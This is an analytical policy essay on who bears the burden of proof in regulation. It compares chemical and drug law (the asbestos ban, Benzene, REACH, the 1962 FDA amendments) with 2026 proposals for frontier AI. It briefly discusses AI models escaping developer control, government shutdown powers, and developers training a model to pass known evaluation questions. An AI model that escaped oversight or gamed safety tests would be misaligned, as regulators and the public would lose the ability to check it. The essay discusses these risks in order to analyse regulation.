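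GAO found in 2009 that EPA had issued rules to control only five existing chemicals since 1976. The burden of proof was only one reason. In 1994, GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* reported that the act's high legal standards discouraged EPA from using it, but also that EPA preferred to deal with chemicals under other laws. Bergeson and Engler (2026), in *TSCA Chemical Safety*, add that the act set goals without requiring EPA to achieve them. Without a duty to act, EPA might have restricted few chemicals even if the burden had been lighter.

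### How the asbestos ban failed

The EPA began work on asbestos in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies, and concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1989, it banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. The agency expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted lives saved in the future. It put the cost at $450 million to $800 million, roughly $2 million to $5 million per life.

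Asbestos companies challenged the ban in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and won. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the court accepted that asbestos was toxic, but TSCA required EPA to use the "least burdensome" rule that would give adequate protection. EPA had compared a total ban with no further regulation, and had not calculated how many lives it could save with warning labels or stricter workplace controls. The court held that EPA had to consider the mildest option first, and could ban a product only if no milder rule would be enough. EPA could not justify a ban just by showing that it would make people safer, because banning nearly any product would do that.

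The judges also examined the figures for each product. Banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. Banning asbestos shingles would cost at least $23 million and save about a third of a life. EPA answered that the ban would save more lives after 2000, when its calculations stopped. The court replied that an agency couldn't choose a period of only 13 years and then rely on benefits it had left out.

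Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths EPA hoped to prevent, and the court found EPA's evidence on them much stronger. But EPA had not studied whether older cars would crash more often with asbestos-free replacement brakes, even though experts it had commissioned raised the possibility. It had also declined to assess substitutes known to cause cancer. This is Sunstein's point about substitute risks, except that here it helped defeat a regulation.

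Once the companies produced credible evidence that a substitute was dangerous, EPA had to answer it, but the court didn't require EPA to seek out and test every substitute. This divides the burden much as the law of self-defence does, with the regulator in the position of the prosecution.

EPA had tried to shift part of the burden to companies. If no adequate substitute for a banned product appeared in time, a company could apply for a waiver, but it would have to convince EPA that it deserved one. The court said EPA could not use the waivers to lighten its own burden of justifying the ban.

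The ban survived only for new uses of asbestos and for products that companies had already stopped making. After that, according to Rothschild (2024), EPA never again tried to ban a chemical under the old act. EPA lost largely because it had to prove that every alternative to a ban would fail, and not only because the burden of proof fell on it. The court indicated that it might have upheld the ban on asbestos brakes for new vehicles if EPA had properly considered the milder options.

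### Benzene and the meaning of a significant risk

The Fifth Circuit cited a 1980 Supreme Court decision, usually called the Benzene case, for the rule that the agency bears the burden. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA had little direct evidence of harm at 10 parts per million. It reasoned that no level of a carcinogen is safe unless proven otherwise, so it should set the lowest limit industry could feasibly meet.

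The Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality that OSHA had to show that long-term exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. For example, he wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol fumes significant.

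The state bore the burden, but the risk it had to prove could be quite small. A rule like this would therefore favour AI developers less than it seems to.

In dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that the decision made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. OSHA then quantified the risk and issued the same limit again in 1987. It estimated that exposure at the old limit over a working lifetime would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, far above Stevens's example. The burden of proof had delayed the protection by about nine years without changing the limit, but it made OSHA produce a risk estimate that anyone could check.

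### What Congress changed in 2016

Congress amended TSCA in 2016. It removed the "least burdensome" requirement, told EPA to ignore costs when judging whether a risk is unreasonable, and made it easier for the agency to order tests. It also set deadlines for EPA to review existing chemicals, starting with a group of ten. According to GAO, EPA must now make a formal determination before a company can manufacture a new chemical.

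For existing chemicals, the burden of proof stayed with EPA, and companies may go on making a chemical until the agency finds that it poses an unreasonable risk. For new chemicals, Congress reversed the default, so companies can no longer begin production just because EPA has not acted.

The changes had some effect. Thirty-five years after the first ban, EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) restricted the one kind of asbestos that American companies still imported. But GAO found in 2023 that EPA was struggling to recruit and keep the staff it needed to meet its deadlines. When products can't be sold until a regulator approves them, a shortage of staff delays safe products as well as dangerous ones.

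### No data, no market

The European Union went further with REACH, a regulation on chemicals that took effect in 2007. Its slogan is "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, and the data requirements grow with the tonnage. The regulation covers chemicals already on the market as well as new ones.

GAO said in 2007 that TSCA generally required EPA to demonstrate unreasonable risk, while REACH required companies to ensure that their chemicals caused no adverse effects. REACH has three parts that work differently, so it is not the single reversed burden that this summary suggests.

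| Part of REACH | Who must do what | If the evidence about danger is evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The company supplies data | The company may sell the chemical |
| Authorisation, for listed chemicals of very high concern | The company justifies continued use | The company may not use the chemical |
| Restriction | Public authorities show an unacceptable risk | The company may sell the chemical |

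Under REACH, registration covers by far the most chemicals, and it mainly reverses the burden of producing evidence. The burden of persuasion moves only for the chemicals listed as needing authorisation. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* explains that a company generally gets authorisation by demonstrating that it can adequately control the risks. It may also succeed by showing that the benefits outweigh the risks and that no suitable alternative exists, so even authorisation doesn't require proof that a chemical is harmless.

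By the last main registration deadline, in 2018, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances under REACH. By comparison, EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 chemicals under the old American act, although registering a substance doesn't always involve new tests. In 2003, the European Commission forecast direct costs to industry of about €2.3 billion over 11 years, but registration cost more than expected. The Commission also estimated possible health benefits of around €50 billion over 30 years. That estimate was based on an assumption about how much disease the rule would prevent, so it can't show that REACH was worth the money.

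The quality of the data was uneven. In 2018, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reported that about a third of the files it checked on the highest-volume chemicals failed to meet at least one data requirement. Companies had to submit a file to sell a chemical, but they had much less reason to submit a good one if nobody was likely to read it closely. The same would be true of AI safety cases if a law required developers to file them but gave no one the staff to review them.

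### Drugs before and after 1962

A 1938 law already required American drug companies to submit evidence of safety. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object within 60 days, a company could usually start selling its drug. This law was enough for an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, to keep the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly telling the company that its evidence was inadequate. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe.

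The scandal nevertheless led Congress to pass a stricter law in 1962. Companies now had to show with "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and wait for the FDA to approve it. The law changed the claim, the standard and the default at once, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed to what followed.

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the law's effect in 1973. American companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year before 1962 but only about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier growth of the drug market to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the law. He concluded that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones, and he put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

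Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. It also fell in Britain, where companies did not yet have to prove that their drugs worked. In 1978, Henry Grabowski and colleagues compared Britain with the United States and found that drug research had become less productive in both countries, but that the decline was steeper in the United States. This suggests that the 1962 law explains only part of the fall. Peltzman's count also treated a minor variation on an old drug as equal to a breakthrough.

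His estimate of the benefits is open to question too. He inferred them largely from what people kept buying, which assumes that doctors and patients soon discover which drugs work. But the 1962 law also applied to drugs that companies had introduced since 1938. Experts reviewed about 3,400 of these products and judged more than 1,000 ineffective, including some that doctors had been prescribing for over 20 years.

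### How strong should the proof be?

The burden has stayed on the company since then, and much of the debate has been about the standard of proof. A drug trial normally has to produce a result that an ineffective drug would produce by chance no more than 2.5% of the time. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, call this figure arbitrary and trace it to quality control in manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does much less harm than keeping an effective drug from dying patients.

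Researchers calculated which threshold for approving a drug would do the least expected harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. Approving an ineffective drug exposes patients to side effects without any benefit, while rejecting an effective one leaves them with the disease. The researchers weighted these two harms using data on how much death and disability each disease causes. They also included the harm to patients who receive an ineffective treatment during the trial, and accounted for the number of people the decision would affect.

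The revised version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), put the best threshold for pancreatic cancer at 23.9% to 27.8%, around ten times the usual figure. The best threshold for prostate cancer, which is less deadly, was 1.2% to 1.5%. The 2015 version gave 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

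An example shows why the answers differ so much. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, half of which work, in trials that detect an effective drug 80% of the time at the 2.5% threshold. The FDA would approve 400 effective drugs and about 12 ineffective ones. If it relaxed the threshold to 25% without changing the size of the trials, it would approve about 492 effective drugs and 125 ineffective ones. Patients would get about 92 more effective drugs and about 112 more ineffective ones. That is probably worthwhile for people who will otherwise die within months, but not for people with a mild illness and an existing treatment.

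FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) uses the earlier version of this research to argue that the FDA is far too conservative. It says officials get blamed when a drug they approved kills someone, but the victims of a drug they blocked lie in an "invisible graveyard". This is a good point about incentives, and officials who approved AI training runs would probably feel the same pressure. But the research doesn't show that the FDA is too strict in general, because it found the usual standard too lenient for prostate cancer.

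The same method could in principle set a standard for AI, but the drug researchers had national statistics on death and disability from each disease, and nobody has comparable figures for frontier models.

### Looking for false alarms

If reversed burdens and other precautionary rules stop many harmless activities, there should be plenty of examples. In a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, looked for them. They searched the literature, interviewed experts in industry, universities and campaign groups, and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as an overreaction. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence had shown, with at least "high confidence", that the risk wasn't there. They sorted the cases as follows:

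| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| No government regulated the activity | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| The precaution would create or increase another risk | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms have little in common, as three of them show. American regulators required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but the way it did so turned out not to apply to people. Regulators were also slow to permit the irradiation of food, which kills bacteria, even after international reviews had found it safe for consumers. In 1971, the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in case a plant disease returned in force, but the disease did not.

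In early 1976, a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, killing one. The strain resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919, so President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the entire country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December, officials had reports of 107 cases of the syndrome, including six deaths.

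One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Others feared that distribution would then take too long. His proposal would have let the government decide later whether to vaccinate, much as a pause between training stages lets a developer decide whether to continue. In hindsight, it would have been the better choice, but if the flu had returned quickly, many people could have died because of the delay.

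Hansen and Tickner's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers. They didn't draw a random sample of regulations, and they took most of their cases from a handful of books by critics. The 28 to 4 split may therefore show that these critics chose bad examples, but it can't be used to estimate the share of all precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. The agency's case studies of missed dangers weren't a random sample either, so comparing the two totals is poor evidence that false alarms are rarer.

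The count of false alarms depends on the review's definition as much as on its sample. The review doesn't count a case as a false alarm if the evidence is unsettled, so it in effect puts the burden of proof on anyone who says the government overreacted. If half of the 32 unsettled cases turned out to be false alarms, the total would rise from 4 to 20. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

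The review would also miss the losses that worry classical liberals most, such as a drug that a company never developed because it couldn't afford the trials. Peltzman tried to count such losses by predicting how many drugs there should have been. His method was open to dispute, but it at least addressed a kind of false alarm that case studies can't find.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

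Drug regulators can demand strong evidence because companies can practically produce it. A company can choose an endpoint, such as survival after five years, and measure it in hundreds or thousands of patients. Researchers studying benzene could count leukaemia cases among workers with different exposures. AI developers can measure how often a model refuses a dangerous request or passes a test, but they have no agreed measure of how likely it is to escape human control. Testing one model thousands of times also differs from testing a drug on thousands of patients, because a single hidden flaw in the model could affect every result.

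Drug regulators can also recover from their mistakes. In the worked example, the usual standard lets about 12 ineffective drugs through. The FDA can withdraw a drug once doctors report problems, but a regulator couldn't accept a dozen approvals that each led to a catastrophe. Some chemicals are more like AI in this respect. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer threatened people all over the world. But even these harms built up slowly enough for governments to respond.

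These differences weaken any claim that a reversed burden would work for frontier models because it works for drugs, as well as the opposing claim that Peltzman's figures predict how much AI innovation such a burden would prevent. Regulators' experience of trying to get evidence carries over best, because it depends less on the kind of harm.

Under the old TSCA, EPA had to show some reason for concern before it could make a company test a chemical. An AI regulator in that position would have to show that a model might be dangerous before it could see the test results. REACH suggests that a government can require data from every company and still bear the burden of persuasion for most products, though someone has to check the data.

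The asbestos case shows why legislators need to word the standard carefully. If a regulator could stop a training run only after proving that every milder measure would fail, it could almost never act before the model existed. Dropping the requirement to consider milder measures would also be a mistake, because containment or a short pause may give most of the protection of a ban. A law could require the regulator to consider alternatives supported by credible evidence, without requiring it to prove that each one would fail.

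Legislators would also have to decide what to do about models already in use. TSCA left tens of thousands of existing chemicals on the market with little scrutiny, while the 1962 drug law required a review of older drugs. If an AI law covered only new models, developers would have a reason to keep adapting old ones.

Drug law also sets different defaults at different stages. A company may begin testing a drug on people 30 days after notifying the FDA, unless the agency objects, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. The early stage requires less proof because it involves fewer people, who have agreed to take part, and because it produces the evidence for the later decision. An AI law could likewise require less proof before training than before release. That would be reasonable only if the danger during training stayed small, since the people a model might harm if it escaped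 have not agreed to the risk.

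## Where laws and bills place the burden, and who decides

In early December 2026, no U.S. federal statute required developers to show that a frontier model was safe before training or releasing it. Members of Congress had proposed several bills that would move toward such a requirement. A Montana law, a presidential order and a bill that Anthropic drafted leave the burden mostly on the government. The table compares ten laws, proposals and public statements on the five parts of a burden of proof, starting with those that give developers the most freedom.

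| Instrument | Claim | Who brings the evidence | Standard | Who judges | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana Right to Compute Act (in force) | A restriction on computing serves a compelling interest | The state | Demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored | Courts | Computing continues |
| Executive Order 14409 (in force) | A model has advanced hacking ability | Developers who volunteer | Classified | Director of the National Security Agency | Release goes ahead |
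| Anthropic's draft bill (unpublished) | A model poses a near-term risk of disaster | Commerce Department | Unknown | A federal judge | Release goes ahead |
| California and New York laws (in force; from January 2027) | The developer broke its disclosure or safety duties | Developer reports, state proves violations | Ordinary civil standard | Courts | Release goes ahead |
| EU AI Act (in force) | The developer has assessed and reduced systemic risks | Developer | No fixed level of risk | European Commission | Release goes ahead |
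| FRONTIER Act (in committee) | The developer's safety framework is adequate | Developer | "Adequate" | Licensed verifiers | Release goes ahead |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft (unpublished) | The developer takes reasonable precautions | Developer, on request | "Reasonable" | Commerce Department, then a court | Release goes ahead unless the government blocks it |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill (not passed) | The developer has taken part in federal testing | Developer | No pass mark | Energy Department | No release |
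| Sanders and Casar bill (not passed) | Development and release will be safe and secure | Developer | A new agency would set it | The new agency | Advanced development pauses |
| Statement on Superintelligence (no legal force) | Superintelligence will be safe and controllable | Unspecified | Broad scientific consensus | Unspecified | No development |

### Making the government prove its case

Montana's Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, lets the state restrict how people own or use computers for lawful purposes only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. The state therefore bears the burden of meeting a high standard. It must also show that nothing less restrictive would work, a requirement much like the one that defeated the EPA's asbestos ban. But the act doesn't bind Congress or any other state, and Montana's legislature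 can repeal it, so it gives a frontier developer little protection.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that this section authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order would not stop a developer from going ahead if, after studying the model for 30 days, the government was still unsure about it or even alarmed.

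*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but emphasizes how much it sets up, including classified NSA tests and a review period before release. If a later Congress wanted to make review compulsory, much of the system would already be in place.

Anthropic has shared its draft bill privately with members of Congress, so the public knows it only from reports. The law firm Baker Botts reports in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and let outside evaluators review them. But the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack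 or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order it. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, said the proposal would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments".

This arrangement splits the two burdens that lawyers distinguish. The developer produces much of the evidence, and the government loses if that evidence is inconclusive. The outcome can then depend on how likely a harm must be to count as a near-term risk. Suppose the department convinces the judge that a model has a 2% chance of helping someone kill 50,000 people over the next three years. That death toll is a thousand times the draft's limit, but the judge might still decide that a 2% chance over three years isn't a near-term risk, and the department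 would then lose even though nobody disputed its estimate.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let an official act without first persuading a judge. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and to keep the ability to shut down their systems. The department would still have to initiate any mandatory slowdown or shutdown, which it could order after consulting other officials. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day.

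### Duties to disclose and submit to checks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. The state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a violation. Because each developer writes its own framework, it largely chooses what it has to show and how strong the evidence must be. A developer that expects the state to enforce its framework also has a reason to promise less in it.

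New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a final version without that ban. Illinois also has a frontier safety law. A comparable bill in Utah died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

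The European Union's AI Act contains a presumption of the kind Ullmann-Margalit described. If a developer trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the European Commission proceeds as if the model poses systemic risk, roughly the risk of serious harm on a large scale. The developer can try to rebut this with "sufficiently substantiated arguments", but the presumption stands unless the Commission is convinced. The developer therefore bears the burden of persuasion on whether the stricter rules for such models apply.

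Those rules require the developer to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer doesn't have to wait for approval, although the Commission can later restrict the model or order its withdrawal. Several leading developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice, in which they promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The code therefore places the burden of showing safety on developers, but also lets them decide whether they have met it.

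Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require every frontier developer to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the time it deploys the model, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office. The largest developers would also need an outside check. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that licensed organisations would assess whether a developer's framework, if followed properly, is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk. A verifier could therefore approve the framework without deciding whether any particular training run was safe.

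The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary on the legislation tracker BillTrack50. This power could apply to a training run, whereas Anthropic's draft reportedly covers only release and use. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. That is sensible because a verifier may find serious gaps in a company's framework long before anyone can prove that one is near.

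Trahan published an outline of a revised bill on November 19 but had not released the text by November 26. The revision would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also require disclosure and audits when a company has AI systems do most of the work of developing their successors, known as recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. The changes would give the government more evidence, but a developer could still proceed if that evidence was inconclusive.

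The draft that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed in 2026 is also unpublished. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. This seems to reverse the burden of proof, but only for the developer's precautions, not for the safety of its model. A company could take every reasonable precaution and still have a dangerous model.

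The Senate bill would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The model could lose much of its commercial value while the case dragged on. Anthropic's draft would instead require the government to go to court before it could stop a release.

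On September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill. In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and they will hold 56 Senate seats from January. That is four short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster and 11 short of the two-thirds of a full Senate needed to override a veto. Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

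### Stopping first

In September 2025, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Under the bill, a developer could not deploy an advanced AI system without taking part in a federal testing programme run by the Department of Energy, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day. The bill would shift the burden of production to developers, but not the burden of persuasion, because it sets no pass mark. A developer that handed over its model would meet the condition for deployment even if the test results were inconclusive or worrying.

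Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has established rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers could not end the pause early by proving that their containment works, because the pause depends on the agency's progress. After the pause, they would have to meet the agency's standard. If the agency were slow to hire staff or finish its rules, the pause would last longer, even if the agency had not found anything dangerous.

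The bill would separately ban superintelligence, including any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". No safety case could exempt a system from this ban, so disputes would be about whether a system fits the definition. People could already argue about whether some existing models do. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. To imprison someone under the most restrictive bill in the table, the state would therefore have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, which is a very heavy burden.

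The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The second condition sets a standard of proof, but the statement doesn't specify who counts as a scientist or how much agreement makes a consensus.

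A consensus may also be weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose 90% of the relevant scientists think superintelligence carries almost no risk of extinction and 10% think the risk is one in two. Most people would call that broad agreement, but giving each scientist's estimate equal weight puts the risk at about 5%. Researchers may also never reach a consensus about a system that nobody has built, so the ban could last indefinitely. The condition about public support addresses the separate complaint that the people at risk never agreed to the danger.

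### Epstein's argument about permits

Every reversed burden needs a judge, and the judge gains power over whoever has to satisfy it. The classical liberal law professor Richard Epstein developed this objection in *The Permit Power Meets the Constitution* (1995), with land use as a leading example. Applied to AI, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Without a permit system, a government that wants to stop a project has to go to court and show that harm is happening or about to happen.
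2. With a permit system, the project can't start until an official agrees, so the official can stop it by doing nothing.
3. Delay is expensive for the applicant and costs the official very little.
4. The official can therefore demand concessions that have nothing to do with the harm.
5. The applicant will usually give in, because a lawsuit takes time and the company will soon need another permit from the same office.

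The third step is especially strong for frontier AI. On the figures given earlier, Anthropic may owe about $3.5 billion a month for computing it can't cancel. A company in that position would make large concessions to avoid a three-month wait, even if it was sure it would win.

Epstein would instead have the government seek an injunction, a court order against a threatened harm. Anthropic's draft bill has nearly this form. An injunction works well when people can see the harm coming, as when a neighbour watches a dangerous wall go up, but an official without access to a model can't see much. An injunction also comes too late if the harm is irreversible by the time anyone can prove it's imminent.

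Someone who accepts the argument from unequal stakes should still count the abuse of permits among the harms of stopping a run. If abuse doubled the harm from every false alarm in the earlier example, the threshold probability would rise from about 0.2% to about 0.4%. This would change some decisions, but not the decision to stop a run with a 2% chance of catastrophe.

### Who can afford the burden

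The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, because it keeps out competitors. A burden of proof can keep out competitors even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a safety case costs $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million.

Most of the bills try to avoid this problem by exempting smaller companies. Anthropic's framework, on which its draft bill is based, would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual research spending on AI exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would cover a well-funded company that trained a frontier model before it had anything to sell. But a company approaching either limit would have to prepare for a large new expense, and might prefer to sell itself to a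 bigger rival.

Anthropic wrote its own bill, which is the kind of behavior Stigler's theory predicts. The bill would override some state laws and prevent every federal agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model, but it would also expose Anthropic's products to outside evaluation and a possible court order. These provisions are consistent with both self-interest and sincere concern about safety, so the company's motives are a poor guide to whether Congress should pass the bill. Congress would do better to ask who could realistically meet the government's burden under it.

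Developers who publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, would find a reversed burden hardest to meet. Anyone can download the weights and run or modify the model. The developers can't monitor those copies or switch them off, so they can't use the control arguments that support many safety cases. They would have to show that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even after others had modified it. The Sanders and Casar definition of superintelligence already covers systems that people could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level.

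A strict reversed burden would therefore probably end the open release of frontier models before anything else. Companies that sell access to closed models would lose some of their cheapest competitors, and outside researchers would lose models they can study without a company's permission. The law would also do little about weights that developers abroad put online. But open release is irreversible, which is one of the better reasons to demand strong evidence beforehand. If open-weight developers find it harder to show that their models are safe because the models really are harder to control, the rule is working as its supporters intend.

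The details of a law can also favour open release by accident. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply only to operators that had earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A company that gave away a powerful model and earned little from it could fall outside the law, even though nobody could shut down the copies.

### Officials with other aims

An official who can delay a model for safety reasons can also delay it for political ones. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill, described in Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, would require audits of high-risk AI systems for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation, which is unrelated to catastrophe. If the same agency ran these audits and safety reviews, a developer might change how its model answered political questions to get safety approval sooner.

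In December 2025, an executive order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The administration used its control over money meant for internet connections to discourage states from regulating AI.

Democrats who want a strong regulator should also consider that, although they will control Congress from January 2027, the Trump administration would run the agency until January 2029. Republicans who built such an agency would face the same problem after losing the presidency.

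A government that decided who could train the most capable models might go beyond favouritism, reserving the models for itself and using them to stay in power. That harm could be as hard to undo as some of the disasters the licence was meant to prevent, so the calculation should count it among the catastrophic losses rather than the ordinary losses from delay. This risk is a strong reason to keep the power to refuse a training run separate from the power to use the resulting model.

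### Companies as judges

If no official judges the evidence, the developer does, so a handful of executives decide how much risk everyone else must accept. The public can't vote them out or demand their records. Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause without asking anyone the decision might harm. On the republican view of freedom discussed earlier, this makes the public unfree even if the companies judge well.

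A classical liberal can answer that companies can't imprison people, which is true and important. They can add that a customer who distrusts one developer can go to another, but that doesn't help much here, because switching chatbots won't protect anyone from an engineered virus.

Letting several companies decide separately can also make it more likely that someone trains a dangerous model. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. If any one of several people can take an action, the most optimistic of them determines whether it happens. Suppose five companies consider training the same dangerous kind of model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). A single regulator with the same error rate would have a 10% chance of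 allowing it.

For safe models, letting each company decide works better. If each company has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking a safe model dangerous, the chance that all five hold back is only 1 in 100,000. A single regulator with the same error rate would stop them all 10% of the time. The argument for reversing the burden is therefore stronger than the argument for liberty when a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm, but weaker for most other products.

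Each side is right that the other's approach concentrates power. Leaving the decision to companies gives it to a few people with a financial interest in going ahead, while requiring a licence gives an official power over all those companies, which no single company has. The practical question is whether a legislature can limit that official's power without making it useless.

### Limits on whoever decides

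The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state law that required cinemas to get a board's approval before showing a film. The Court allowed advance review only with strict safeguards. The censor bore the burden of proving that the law didn't protect the film. The censor also had to license the film or go to court within a short, fixed period, and the court had to decide quickly.

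An AI law could follow the same procedure. The developer would wait, say, 30 days while officials tested the model, and then the government would have to go to court or let the release go ahead. This would prevent most of the abuse Epstein describes, since an official could no longer stop a model by doing nothing. However, the government would lose if the evidence was evenly balanced. To reverse the burden, a legislature could keep the deadline and the quick hearing but require the developer to persuade the judge. The developer would still get a prompt decision from someone other than the official who had delayed the release.

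A deadline for an agency's decision helps only if missing it has a consequence. Under the original TSCA, silence from the EPA counted as permission, so an overworked agency let new chemicals through unexamined. If silence counted as refusal, an overworked agency would block new chemicals instead. Sending undecided cases to a judge would avoid both results, but the judge would have little help from the agency.

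Published criteria would make it harder for officials to invent new demands. Executive Order 14409 instead uses a classified process to decide which models count as covered frontier models, though the government may share its assessments with developers. Some secrecy makes sense because a detailed test of hacking ability could teach attackers something, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. But developers can't tell whether an official is strict or biased unless the government publishes at least the level of risk it considers acceptable and the procedure it follows. It could do that and still keep the test questions secret.

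Court review gives a developer someone else to persuade, but judges know less about AI than the agency does. In the asbestos case, judges rejected most of a ban that the EPA had spent ten years preparing. A court might have to decide an AI case in weeks, using evidence that even specialists dispute. If judges defer to the agency, review gives the developer little protection, and if they don't, a clever company may be able to defeat a justified order. The legislature can reduce this problem by specifying what level of risk matters, instead of leaving courts to interpret words such as "reasonable" and "imminent".

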